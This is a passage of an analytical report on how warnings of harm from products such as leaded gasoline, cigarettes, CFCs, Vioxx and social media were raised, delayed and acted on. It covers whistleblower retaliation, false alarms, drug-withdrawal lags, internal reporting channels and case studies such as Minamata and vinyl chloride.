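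Real lists also include insiders who spoke after someone else had raised the alarm. Jeffrey Wigand and Frances Haugen are two of the best-known whistleblowers, but doctors had warned about nicotine and about social media's effects on teenagers years before they spoke. If six such insiders are added to the invented list, insiders make up 15 of its 16 names, or 94%, although they still found only 20 of the 100 harms.

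The fraud study has the opposite weakness. It leaves out frauds that nobody caught and frauds that companies stopped before the public heard of them. Employees may have reported many of the frauds that companies stopped. If internal reporting works well, few of those frauds become scandals, so a study of scandals will make insiders look less useful than they are.

The SEC's figure falls between those of the two studies. Beri and Baker cite its finding that 62% of whistleblowers were insiders. This figure covers only people who came to the SEC's whistleblower programme, so it also leaves out harms that researchers or journalists exposed without going through it.

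### How fraud differs from physical harm

The fraud results probably do not carry over directly to dangerous products. A company that invents sales keeps the evidence in its own records, and several employees usually know or help. Outsiders have to infer the fraud from published accounts. Dyck and colleagues estimated that access to inside information made a given group 15 percentage points more likely to be the one that revealed a fraud. This advantage faded when they gave more weight to the largest frauds, perhaps because outsiders put more effort into big cases.

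Physical harm often leaves traces that a company cannot hide. James Lovelock measured CFCs in Atlantic air, Herbert Needleman found lead in children's teeth, and London researchers found mesothelioma among people who had only lived near an asbestos factory. Somebody inside always knows about a deliberate fraud, but a company may not know about a physical harm it causes, as seems to have happened with CFCs before 1974. Both differences should make outsiders more important in detecting physical harm than fraud.

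But when the company holds the best evidence, as Merck did for Vioxx, a physical harm can be almost as hard to see from outside as accounting fraud. Who holds the evidence therefore matters more than whether the harm is physical. On social media, for example, outsiders could read the calls to violence in Myanmar, but only Instagram could survey a random sample of its users.

No list of harmful products is as systematic as the list of fraud lawsuits, although studies of drug withdrawals come close. The European Environment Agency chose the cases for its second *Late lessons* volume with advice from scientists, including the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy that the asbestos researcher Irving Selikoff helped to found. The prominence of independent scientists in those cases may partly reflect their role in choosing them.

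### How often whistleblowers suffer for it

Both studies found that most of the insiders they could identify had suffered for speaking out. Dyck and colleagues examined 27 cases in which an employee had revealed the fraud. The employee stayed anonymous in ten of them. In 82% of the other 17, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them out or greatly changed their job. This figure relies on the employees' allegations and includes some people who suffered for other reasons. One was a HealthSouth vice-president who went to prison for his own part in the fraud, and another was a chief executive who resigned after forcing his company to disclose its problems.

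Beri and Baker found that 17 of the 30 people in their cases definitely suffered retaliation and that the evidence on three more was unclear, which gives a range of 57% to 67%. The most common forms were harassment (27–37%) and unjust dismissal (20–30%), and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half the group, but at least five ended up better off.

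Neither figure gives the risk for an ordinary employee who reports a problem. Both samples consist of disputes serious enough to become public, so they leave out employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the fault, as well as those who gave up after the first threat. The studies do show what a potential whistleblower sees in the best-known examples. At least 13 of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's sample reported despite fearing retaliation.

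### How often the warnings were wrong

The first *Late lessons* volume, like the five famous cases, included no false alarms. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable.

For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts. They collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They accepted a case only if a government had acted on the warning and scientists had later become highly confident, meaning at least 67% sure, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases passed:

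- the American plan to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976;
- the warning label that the United States required on the sweetener saccharin from 1977, after it caused bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to apply to people;
- American regulators' long reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation;
- a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned in force.

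About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. The rest included warnings that governments never acted on and precautions that created new risks.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced", but four out of 88 is not an error rate for warnings, because the 88 were cases that critics had chosen to attack, not a sample of all warnings. The definition also leaves out some plainly false alarms. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Large studies found no link, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner did not count this case because no government had restricted the vaccine. That is reasonable for a study of regulation, but a study of warnings would have to include it.

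Their standard of proof also favours the people who raise alarms. A suspected risk stays "unsettled" until scientists are confident that it does not exist, which they rarely can be. Kehoe's rule for leaded gasoline instead put the burden of proof on those who claimed harm.

Critics of precaution, including the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that needless rules deprive people of useful products. The risk analyst John Graham adds that avoiding one danger can increase another. He blames American dependence on fossil fuels on fear of nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Hansen and Tickner answer that utilities had begun cancelling reactors years before the accident because of cost. Their objection weakens his example, but their own category of precautions that created new risks supports his general point. The European Environment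 Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a later chapter of the same volume, attributes much of the opposition to "vested interests". Some critics did have such interests, but that does not show they were wrong about a particular risk.

Other records show that accusations often fail, but not how often sincere warnings fail. Of the 501 lawsuits against large companies in the fraud study, 285 (57%) failed the economists' filters, but many of those suits were lawyers' reactions to a falling share price. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people, but a tip can be true and still not earn an award. The chance of a large reward does not seem to have encouraged baseless claims in healthcare, where a smaller share of the lawsuits failed than in other industries.

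The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme that December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. They stopped it because a rare nerve disease, Guillain–Barré syndrome, was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. Before the programme began, a member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but other officials thought it would then take too long to distribute. If they had followed the suggestion, the false alarm would have cost money but caused no illness.

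## How long warnings took and what ended the wait

Officials acted within months on the 1976 swine flu scare, which proved to be a false alarm. Warnings about leaded gasoline, cigarettes, CFCs, Vioxx and social media mostly took years or decades to lead to lasting rules.

| Product | First alarm | First public warning | First binding action | Removal or present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | October 1922: William Mansfield Clark, government chemist | October 1924: Yandell Henderson, academic, in newspapers | Late 1924: local sales bans, soon lifted. December 1973: US national limit | US ban for road vehicles in 1996; last country stopped in 2021 |
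| Cigarettes (lung cancer) | 1912: Isaac Adler, physician | Same | 1966: warning on American packs | Still on sale |
| CFCs | June 1974: Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, academics | Same | March 1977: Oregon's spray-can ban. 1978: US ban | Developed countries ended nearly all production by 1996 |
| Vioxx | November 1996: Merck scientist | August 2001: three cardiologists | April 2002: new US label | Withdrawn in September 2004 |
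| Social media (teenage depression) | 2011: two paediatricians | Same | July 2025: British rules on harmful posts | Still in use; Australia bars under-16s from accounts |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Adler only suspected tobacco, and he did not single out cigarettes. Specialists could read about the clotting mechanism of Vioxx in 1999 and about the heart attacks in Merck's VIGOR trial in 2000, but the cardiologists' paper was the first prominent public warning. The social media entry uses the date of the British rules, but the date could be earlier if we counted the broader duties that other governments placed on platforms.

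Facebook banned 20 people and organisations in Myanmar in August 2018, almost six years after the first warning. This case does not fit the table because no law or court had required the ban.

### How the choice of dates changes the lag

The same case can look fast or slow, depending on which dates a historian picks.

| Product | A short count | A long count |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | Weeks: newspaper reports to local bans, 1924 | 73 years: Clark's memo to the US ban |
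| Cigarettes | 16 years: the large studies of 1950 to the pack warning | 54 years: Adler to the pack warning |
| CFCs | 4 years: Molina and Rowland's paper to the US spray-can ban | 13 years: the same paper to the 1987 treaty |
| Vioxx | 8 months: the cardiologists' paper to the new label | Almost 8 years: the Merck memo to withdrawal |
| Social media | 4 years: Frances Haugen's documents to the British rules | 14 years: the paediatricians' report to the British rules |

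Leaded gasoline had the shortest wait of these cases if the count ends at the first local bans, and the longest if it ends at the first lasting limit. The local bans were a response to a sudden poisoning of workers and did not last. The first lasting American limit came 51 years after Clark's memo. Germany restricted lead from 1972, as Needleman and Gee note, so a worldwide count would be about two years shorter. Historians also disagree about when American sales ended. Kovarik gives 1986, when the EPA had just sharply cut the permitted amount of lead, and Needleman and Gee give 1995.

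The warning about CFCs led to a national rule within four years, but that rule, a ban on their use in spray cans, covered only one group of products in one country. The treaty came 13 years after the warning and was the first agreement broad enough to slow the damage worldwide.

The choice of start date changes the length of the wait most for cigarettes. Counting from Franz Müller's small 1939 study, which falls halfway between a doctor's suspicion and strong evidence, gives 27 years. The wait was longer for nicotine addiction, where a court ordered American tobacco companies to publish a statement 64 years after Lennox Johnston's 1942 report.

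### What 462 withdrawn drugs add

Medicines provide a much larger sample. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched medical databases, textbooks and regulators' records for drugs withdrawn between 1950 and 2014. They found 644, then excluded herbal and over-the-counter products, drugs withdrawn for commercial reasons and a few others. For each of the remaining 462, they looked up when someone first published a report of the harm and when the drug was first withdrawn in any country.

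The median wait between those two dates was six years, and for the middle half of the drugs it ranged from 1 to 15 years. Vioxx fell within that range, since Merck withdrew it almost four years after the VIGOR article. But the researchers relied on published reports, so they could not have measured the wait from a private memo like Merck's. They also included only withdrawn drugs. A product that stays on sale, as cigarettes have, would be left out, so the typical wait for all harmful drugs is probably longer than six years.

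Most withdrawals were based on weak evidence. For 330 of the drugs (71%), the best evidence available was case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. For another 56, it was reasoning about how the drug acts in the body. Studies that followed groups of patients supported 43 withdrawals, randomised trials supported 27 and systematic reviews supported only six.

Doctors reported harm sooner after launch for newer drugs, but drugs whose harm was reported early were not withdrawn any faster after that first report. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators found it hard to tell whether a drug had caused the harm and responded inconsistently. Only 43 of the drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

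The median wait was shorter, at three years, for drugs launched after 1960. Some of that improvement may only reflect the study's cutoff, because it included only drugs withdrawn by 2014. The wait for a drug launched in 2005 could therefore not exceed nine years, while the wait for one launched in 1955 could last almost 60. But over 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half of the whole sample, so the response may have improved somewhat.

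Reports of deaths did not reliably speed up withdrawals either. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), the same team examined 95 drugs withdrawn at least partly because patients had died. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 (38%) were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, but 38 (47%) stayed on sale for more than two years. The longest wait was for phenobarbital, a sedative. A doctor reported a death in 1929, but no country withdrew the drug until Sweden did in 1985.

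Doctors published the reports of deaths for 72 of the 95 drugs, and clinical trials revealed the deaths for only two. Vioxx was therefore unusual in that its maker's own trials gave the strongest early evidence of harm. These figures would not include deaths that a company knew about and did not publish.

Drugs that killed people through overdose stayed on sale for an average of 13 years after the first reported death, compared with four years for drugs that killed at normal doses. Regulators may have judged a drug acceptable if patients took it correctly.

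### Testing the proposed causes of delay

Le Menestrel and Rode reviewed cases from both volumes of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, a chapter of the second volume. In virtually all of the cases, companies expected to make money by carrying on. Le Menestrel and Rode also blame scientific uncertainty, company influence over research, gaps in regulation and the human tendency to play down inconvenient risks. But they drew mainly on cases in which companies had ignored warnings, and testing whether a cause matters also requires looking at cases where the wait was short.

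| Proposed cause | Leaded gasoline | Cigarettes | CFCs | Vioxx | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or invisible harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For some harms |
| Company control of research | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| High standard of proof | Yes | Yes | At times | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of substitutes | No | Partly | Not for sprays | No | Partly |
| Large revenue at stake | Yes | Yes | Less so | Yes | Yes |
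| Weak regulators | Until 1970 | Yes | At times | Partly | Yes |

Leaded gasoline gives the clearest evidence that slow or invisible harm prolonged the wait, because the same product from the same makers caused both fast and slow harm. Local governments banned sales within weeks when workers went mad and died, but the slow poisoning of the public continued for decades. In a study of 25 diet drugs, the median wait was half a year for drugs that damaged the heart and seven years for drugs that caused abuse or dependence (*Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016).

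Two cases count against this explanation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when nobody could see ozone loss. Facebook responded slowly to the calls to violence in Myanmar, even though they were plainly visible.

Leaded gasoline best fits the explanation that warnings took longer when companies controlled the research. Industry paid for nearly all the research for 40 years, and Herbert Needleman's study of children's teeth used federal money that became available only after 1970. Merck held most of the evidence on Vioxx. Cigarettes fit less well, because independent researchers had published strong evidence 16 years before the pack warning. CFC makers paid outside scientists but did not control the main findings, and the wait over CFCs was comparatively short.

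**A high standard of proof can delay action.** The European Environment Agency points out that governments can demand anything from "reasonable grounds for concern" to proof "beyond reasonable doubt", and that choosing between them is a political decision. The choice mattered for the American rule on leaded gasoline, which judges first struck down as "arbitrary and capricious". In 1976, when the evidence about lead had hardly changed, the court reversed that decision, holding that action under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm".

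In the 1980s, the British government asked a medical panel whether lead was doing children "obvious harm", a question that almost guaranteed a cautious answer. By contrast, countries did not wait for scientists to explain the ozone hole before signing the CFC treaty, and regulators withdrew most of the 462 drugs based on case reports rather than waiting for more proof.

**Lack of substitutes**

Spray cans and refrigerators used the same kinds of chemicals, CFCs, and the same science applied to both, but companies could easily replace CFCs only in spray cans. The United States restricted their use in spray cans four years after the first warning, while restrictions on their use in refrigerators came only with the Montreal Protocol.

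Leaded gasoline is strong evidence against the availability of a substitute as the cause. In 1925, a few months after telling the Washington conference that lead was indispensable, Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote privately that his company's benzene blend was "equal or superior" at preventing knock, according to Kovarik. Benzene causes cancer, so it was a poor replacement, but alcohol was also available. In 1933 the US Navy found that gasoline with 20% alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded fuel, but nobody published the result. Patients also had many painkillers to choose from besides Vioxx. And a warning label, the first binding action on both Vioxx and cigarettes, does not require a substitute.

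Revenue was at stake to some extent in every case, so it cannot by itself explain why some waits were much longer than others. Changes in a company's stake over time are more informative. GM sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, and eight years later it announced that its new cars would need unleaded fuel. DuPont, which still made the lead additive, fought the lead limits in court. Needleman recalled a DuPont representative telling him at dinner that the company's economists expected gasoline sales to level off, so it would not spend $100 million on finding a safer additive. This is one man's memory of a conversation over wine, but it fits what the company did.

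The prospect of losing money can also make a company act early. The asbestos maker Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims from people its products had harmed. In 1986, soon after learning that its fibreglass might cause cancer, it labelled the material a possible carcinogen, against its lawyers' wishes. About five years later, the company learned that the excess of cancers among fibreglass workers was too small to justify the label, as Le Menestrel and Rode recount.

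Weak regulators prolonged the wait. The Public Health Service had no power to restrict leaded gasoline, and the EPA issued a limit three years after Congress gave it clear authority. Congress did not give the FDA authority over cigarettes until 2009. But legal authority did not guarantee prompt or sustained action. The FDA had ample authority over medicines and still took 22 months to change the Vioxx label. The EPA pursued regulation of CFCs under one president and lost interest under the next.

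Some regulators also had reasons to ignore warnings. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, who had asked the first official question about leaded gasoline, later wrote dozens of letters recommending it to health officials abroad. He reported to Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon, whose Gulf Oil company had exclusive contracts to distribute the fuel in the south-eastern United States. Needleman and Gee's chapter suggests a connection between Mellon's business interest and Cumming's letters but does not prove one.

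Five cases cannot show which of these six causes matters most. Leaded gasoline and cigarettes had the longest waits and also had most of the causes at once, so comparing products cannot separate the effects of each cause. The causes also strengthen one another. A company that controls the research can keep the evidence weak, and weak evidence matters more when the law demands strong proof. Comparisons within a single case, such as CFC sprays against refrigerators, are more convincing because fewer things differ. Even these comparisons cannot establish the typical wait for a harmful product, because all five cases became famous partly through their delays.

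### What ended each wait

The placebo comparison in the APPROVe trial was the decisive measurement that ended the wait for action on Vioxx. Neither the drug's revenue nor the FDA's powers had changed in the week between the results and the withdrawal.

Measurement also mattered for CFCs, alongside substitutes. Consumers and manufacturers were abandoning CFC sprays before the federal ban. When governments signed the treaty, 28 months after Joe Farman's team published its ozone readings, DuPont expected to profit from replacements. DuPont decided to stop making CFCs just after the international panel reported further measurements in March 1988.

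The first lasting American limit on lead in gasoline, issued in 1973, resulted from a new law, a new agency and an environmental group's lawsuit that set a deadline, rather than from any single measurement. Clair Patterson's work came before the limit, but Needleman's study of children came six years after it, and the yearly surveys of Americans' blood lead described in *Lead in petrol* (1990) began only in 1976. Four days before the EPA issued the rule, a full-page newspaper advertisement claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000.

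The catalytic converter then gave car makers a reason to want unleaded fuel, apart from any concern for children's health. Something similar happened in Europe. In 1981 British ministers refused to require lead-free gasoline, after the transport, energy and finance ministries overruled health and environment. When an official commission recommended it in April 1983, the government agreed within half an hour. A well-funded campaign and an approaching election had changed the politics. Germany supported the British proposal because it wanted converters to protect its dying forests from other pollutants in exhaust. In their chapter, Needleman and Gee ask what would have happened if someone had invented a converter that tolerated lead.

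An industry that loses money from a hazard can be a powerful ally for people who warn about it. French oyster growers strongly supported limits on tributyltin, a boat paint ingredient that harmed their oysters. Smokers and teenage Instagram users had no such industry supporting them.

Independent studies and the Surgeon General's 1964 report led to the first warning label on cigarettes. Leaked documents and lawsuits came three decades later, so they could not have produced it.

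With social media, leaks and lawsuits have played a larger part from the start. American states, for example, investigated Meta after Haugen's disclosures. Britain and Australia passed their laws before the resulting cases finished, while researchers still disagreed about how much the platforms harm the average teenager.

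## What happens to a warning raised inside a company

Half of the well-known whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied had first reported to someone inside their organisation, and in a much larger British sample the share was nine in ten. For such a warning to protect anyone, an employee has to notice the harm, decide to speak and choose whom to tell, and the person told has to respond. Warnings fail at each of these steps. If the response is poor, the employee can give up, try someone else inside or go outside.

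### Noticing a problem and staying silent

People who have done a job for years may stop noticing anything odd about it. In *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 people who had helped the US government sue drug makers in 17 cases. Most of the cases concerned overcharging public health programmes or promoting medicines for unapproved uses, and a few concerned hidden side effects. Twenty-two of the 26 worked for the accused company. Of these, ten became aware of the problem soon after joining the company and six after being promoted.

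Many people who notice a problem say nothing. In 2000 the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken used the term "organisational silence" for workplaces where staff widely believe that speaking up is useless or dangerous. They argued that managers encourage this belief when they dislike bad news and assume that employees who bring it are acting out of self-interest. In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They feared being seen as troublemakers or thought nothing would change. The sample was small, but the interviews show how managers can mistake silence for a sign that all is well.

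Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe interviewed more than 200 whistleblowers in the United States and reported in 1999 that many had become whistleblowers almost by accident. They had mentioned a problem to a manager, expecting the manager to fix it, and learned only from the reaction that they had done something risky. Attempts to discredit them often made them more determined. Researchers had long treated speaking up as a single decision made after weighing the risks, but whistleblowers describe something less deliberate.

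The drug company employees were similar. Only six of the 26 people had set out to bring a fraud case. Others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had sued because family or friends urged them to. All 26 said the reward had not motivated them, though they said so after receiving a median of $3 million. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed fraud more often where the law offered rewards. Their finding and what the 26 people said could both be true if money matters little when someone first complains to a manager but more when that person later decides whether to sue.

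### Choosing whom to tell

The best data on the later steps come from a British charity, Public Concern at Work, which runs an advice line for people worried about wrongdoing at work. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) analysed advisers' notes on 1,000 callers from 2009 and 2010. Of these, 868 had already raised their concern at least once, 484 at least twice and 142 at least three times.

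The table shows the main recipients. A "hopeful" result means that the caller trusted the resulting investigation or that the wrongdoing had stopped.

| Person or body told | Share of first attempts | Share of second attempts | Hopeful result, first attempt | Hopeful result, second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 52% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Higher management | 22% | 33% | 20% | 13% |
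| Specialist channel, such as internal audit or a hotline | 4% | 10% | 38% | 31% |
| Regulator | 4% | 11% | 53% | 59% |
| Other outside body, such as the police | 2% | 11% | 64% | 53% |

Most employees first raised their concerns with line managers, who were the least likely to help. One reason is that in 72% of cases the wrongdoer ranked above the employee, so the line manager might have been involved in the wrongdoing or unable to stop it.

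Employees seem to have done better by finding a more independent listener than by repeating themselves to management. The overall share of hopeful results rose from 16% at the first attempt to 25% at the second, and Vandekerckhove and Phillips suggest that persistence pays. Excluding attempts made to regulators and other outside bodies, however, the share rose only from 14% to 16%. The comparison is rough, because people who went outside the company may have had stronger evidence, and only 33 first attempts with a known result went to these bodies.

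Even a hopeful result did not mean the problem had been solved. Callers described the results of 69 approaches to regulators over their first three attempts, and the wrongdoing had stopped in only two cases. Some investigations were probably still under way when the caller last rang.

Hotlines had two weaknesses. They usually promise callers confidentiality, but of the 66 people whose last known attempt was to a specialist channel, only 12 had gone there first. Most of the others had already told a manager, who could easily guess who had complained. Also, none of the 113 unskilled workers in the sample used a specialist channel first. Vandekerckhove and Phillips suggest that these workers may see a hotline as just another part of management.

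### The response, and going outside

The most common response to a warning was to do nothing. Only 331 of the 868 callers mentioned how management had treated them. After their first attempt, 7% of those 331 had received support, 64% had suffered a punishment short of dismissal, such as harassment or demotion, and 29% had lost their jobs. The dismissed callers made up about 11% of all 868. The risk for an ordinary employee is probably lower, since satisfied employees had little reason to ring an advice line. Seniority gave little protection. Among callers who described a response, 35% of managers had lost their jobs, compared with 23% of unskilled workers.

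At the drug companies, 18 of the 22 employees first tried to settle the matter internally. One took his complaint from his department head up to the chief executive. Superiors dismissed the complaints of 12 employees and told them to do as instructed, and assured four others that the practices were legal.

As attempts failed, more people in the British sample turned to a formal grievance procedure, which accounted for a quarter of third attempts. Vandekerckhove and Phillips consider this the wrong tool, because a whistleblower is a witness passing on information for someone else to investigate. A grievance procedure treats a concern about patients or customers as a personal complaint that the employee has to prove.

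Taking a warning outside the company often harmed the employee, even when the case succeeded. The drug company cases took an average of 4.9 years. Eighteen of the 22 employees said their company had put pressure on them, at least eight described financial ruin, and only two still worked in the pharmaceutical industry afterwards. The four outsiders who brought cases reported no such problems. Kesselheim and colleagues found that 22 of the 26 still thought they had done something important, though most felt the money had not made up for the damage. All 26 had won settlements, so people whose cases failed may well have fared worse.

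Legal protection often comes too late to prevent this damage. British law lets workers seek redress from an employment tribunal after an employer has dismissed or mistreated them for making a protected disclosure. According to Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, people often misunderstand what this protection means or how to qualify for it, and most of the whistleblowers in its research felt victimised by their employer.

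### Hajime Hosokawa and cat 400

In some companies, the warning comes from a doctor or scientist whose job is to look for harm. The Chisso company ran a chemical factory at Minamata, in southern Japan, and a hospital for its staff. In May 1956 the hospital's director, Hajime Hosokawa, told the local health centre about patients with an unknown disease of the nervous system. Investigators soon traced the disease to fish from Minamata Bay, where the factory drained its waste.

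In September 1958 the factory redirected its waste from acetaldehyde production from the bay to the Minamata River. Hosokawa objected, and pointed out that if people near the river fell ill, it would prove that the waste was to blame. Managers went ahead, and from 1959 patients appeared in villages along the wider coast, as the European Environment Agency recounts in its second *Late lessons* volume.

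Researchers at Kumamoto University concluded in July 1959 that the poison was mercury, but they suspected the wrong part of the factory. When they asked what organic chemicals it made, the company had mentioned only vinyl chloride. Hosokawa could get the acetaldehyde waste, and he gave it to cat number 400 every day for 78 days. On 7 October 1959 he recorded that it had Minamata disease. Managers kept the result secret and forbade further experiments, much as Philip Morris later shut down Victor DeNoble's work on nicotine. They let Hosokawa resume in 1960, and more cats fell ill. He resigned in April 1962 without having published anything.

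Outsiders learned of the experiment by chance. Later in 1962 Jun Ui, an engineering student, and the photographer Shisei Kuwabara visited another doctor at the factory and saw a note about the cats. Kuwabara photographed it while the doctor was out of the room, and Hosokawa confirmed that it was genuine. Ui described the experiments in a monthly magazine around 1965. In 1970 Hosokawa, who had lung cancer, testified from his hospital bed in the first lawsuit over the disease, and he died later that year. By the time he testified, Chisso had stopped making acetaldehyde, and the government had officially blamed the factory in September 1968.

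Prompt publication of the cat result would have pointed the university researchers to the right process about three years before they traced it themselves. Because the cat had fallen ill from the waste itself, the result would also have weakened the trade ministry's main objection, that nobody could explain how the factory's inorganic mercury became organic mercury. But publication might not have stopped the pollution. The health ministry had declined in 1957 to ban the bay's fish, though it already knew they were making people ill, and trade officials were pressing other departments never to stop the factory.

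### John Creech and vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas that manufacturers turn into the plastic PVC. John Creech, a doctor at B.F. Goodrich's PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, warned his company about it twice, with very different results.

In 1964 Creech found four workers from the same part of the plant whose finger bones were wasting away. Goodrich's medical director asked a doctor at another plant to look for similar cases "as quietly as possible". Company researchers published 31 cases in 1967. Creech later testified that the first draft he saw named vinyl chloride as the cause but that the printed article did not.

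The American chemical makers' trade association then paid the University of Michigan to study the disease. In 1969 the researchers advised keeping vinyl chloride below 50 parts per million (ppm) in the air, a tenth of the accepted limit for workers. A committee of the association voted seven to three against accepting their report as written. The committee accepted a version that described the cause as unknown, and the limit stayed at 500 ppm. Dow Chemical's toxicologists had already recommended 50 ppm in 1961.

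Creech's second warning concerned angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that only about 25 Americans developed each year. CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974), a report to the US public health agency by Creech and others, describes four cases in a section of the plant that employed about 270 people. At the national rate, a group of that size would have one case in roughly 30,000 years. A single doctor could therefore notice the problem, which no single doctor could have done with smoking and lung cancer. Even so, Creech could easily have missed it, because doctors had diagnosed two of the men with only cirrhosis and found the cancer at autopsy. The University of Louisville's *UofL experts at the forefront of vinyl chloride health issues research* (2024) instead credits local surgeons with noticing the cluster and approaching the plant, but the documents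 from the 1970s name Creech.

The fourth of these men died on 19 December 1973. Goodrich told the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, on 22 January 1974 and issued a press release the next day. The federal workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), issued an emergency limit of 50 ppm on 5 April and adopted a permanent limit of 1 ppm that October. The industry challenged the permanent limit and lost in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the companies' record as "a course of continued procrastination".

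### The animal results that companies kept secret

Manufacturers had known for more than a year that vinyl chloride caused liver cancer in animals. In 1970 P. L. Viola, an Italian doctor working for the chemical company Solvay, publicly reported the first cancer findings, which were tumours in rats that had breathed the gas at 30,000 ppm. European manufacturers then helped to pay for larger experiments by Cesare Maltoni in Bologna. He found liver and kidney cancer at 250 ppm, half the legal exposure limit for American workers.

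In 1972 American companies signed an agreement to keep Maltoni's results confidential. At a meeting in Washington that November, an official of the British company ICI would not discuss the research until everyone had cleared the tables of notepaper. Two months later NIOSH ordered companies to disclose what they knew about the hazards.

Industry representatives met NIOSH on 17 July 1973. The Second Circuit treated this as the date they disclosed the 250 ppm result. According to the European Environment Agency's chapter, which draws on company papers that came out later, they mentioned only Viola's much higher dose. If so, they withheld the most important finding until 1974. Maltoni had presented early results at a conference in Bologna in April 1973, but regulators do not seem to have noticed.

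### Why Goodrich reported and Chisso did not

Both doctors found persuasive evidence and took it to their employers. Creech's character cannot explain his success in 1974, because he held the same job at the same company in 1964, when his earlier warning had no effect.

| | Chisso, 1959 | Goodrich, 1964 | Goodrich, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One poisoned cat | Four workers with a bone disease | Deaths from a very rare cancer |
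| Could outsiders find it alone? | Not without the factory's waste | With difficulty | Yes, from medical records |
| Outside authority | Trade ministry protected the factory | No federal workplace safety agency | OSHA and NIOSH, both new |
| Managers' response | Secrecy and a ban on tests | Quiet inquiries | Report to the authorities |

By 1974 Goodrich had much less to gain from silence. Hospitals held the dead men's records, other companies had similar cases, and by May the industry had reported 13 deaths. NIOSH had already demanded information, and after Maltoni's results, managers could not plausibly call the cancers a coincidence. The European Environment Agency's chapter concludes that his work influenced Goodrich's decision, although it quotes no document that records what the company's managers were thinking. Chisso's managers, by contrast, held evidence that nobody else could produce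 and had powerful officials on their side.

The regulators also had an unusually easy case. *Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride* (Falk and Steenland, 1998) attributes the quick new limits to evidence from people and animals arriving almost together. The cancer had few other known causes, and only a few dozen American plants made vinyl chloride or PVC. If the gas had caused ordinary lung cancer, Creech might never have noticed. The industry predicted that the 1 ppm limit would cost up to $90 billion, but a later analysis put the cost at $278 million. The limit came too late for many workers, because the cancer usually takes about 20 years to develop. An international register had counted 173 deaths by October 1993.

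### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation has a reporting channel that does not depend on a manager's goodwill. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning on to TWA and other airlines.

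The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A report goes through these stages:

- The reporter describes the event and gives a name, so that NASA's analysts can ring with questions.
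- Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and look for urgent hazards.
- NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, which serves as dated proof of the report, and removes other identifying details.
- NASA sends alerts about hazards to the FAA, airlines, airports or manufacturers, and puts reports without names into a public database.

The FAA will not impose a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days and had not broken the rules in the previous five years, though it may still find that the pilot broke a rule. This immunity does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

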